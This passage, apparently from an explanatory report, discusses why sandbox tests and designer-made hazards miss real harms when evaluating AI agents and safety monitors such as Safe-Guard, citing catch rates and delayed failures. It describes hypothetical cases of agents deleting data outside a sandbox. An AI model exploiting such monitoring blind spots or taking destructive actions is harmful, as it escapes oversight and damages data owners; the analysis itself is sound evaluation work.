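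People's reactions are even harder to reproduce. An agent can send an email in a sandbox and the log will record it as sent, but no customer reads it, takes offence or acts on a wrong price. A service that restarts quickly when nobody is using it may collapse when thousands of customers reconnect at once. An hour-long test will also miss harm that takes a year to appear. Even Safe-Guard's one-second forecasts miss some delayed harm. In one set of 400 trials, 12 of the 39 remaining hazards happened after a movement it had approved was over, for instance when the arm set an object down badly and it toppled later.

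A sandbox is also unsafe for some tests. If the agent still holds working passwords for real services, a command run in the sandbox can delete something outside it. A faithful copy of production may also contain customers' private data, which the company then has to protect in two places.

Made-up hazards are also limited to what their designers thought of. Shan and colleagues chose the ways to alter a movement, somebody planted the traps in Dai and Wang's tasks, and language models generated the dangerous runs in JANUS. Testing on a kind of hazard left out of training helps, but the designers had thought of that kind too. A hazard nobody thought of may resemble the training data even less, so the 61.3% is probably optimistic for such hazards.

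Besides the altered demonstrations, Shan and colleagues tested an earlier version of Safe-Guard on movements that the robot's own policy proposed. It caught 84.2% of the made-up hazards in new scenes, but only 74.0% of the hazards that the policy produced. With the made-up hazards, risky movements are also far more common in the training data (29%) than among the policy's proposals (about 2%).

The hypothetical company's engineers would certainly think to simulate deleting the live database in their sandbox. They are less likely to think of removing the owner's name from the sandbox database and then running `tidy-storage`, because they don't know that someone has removed the name from the real one.
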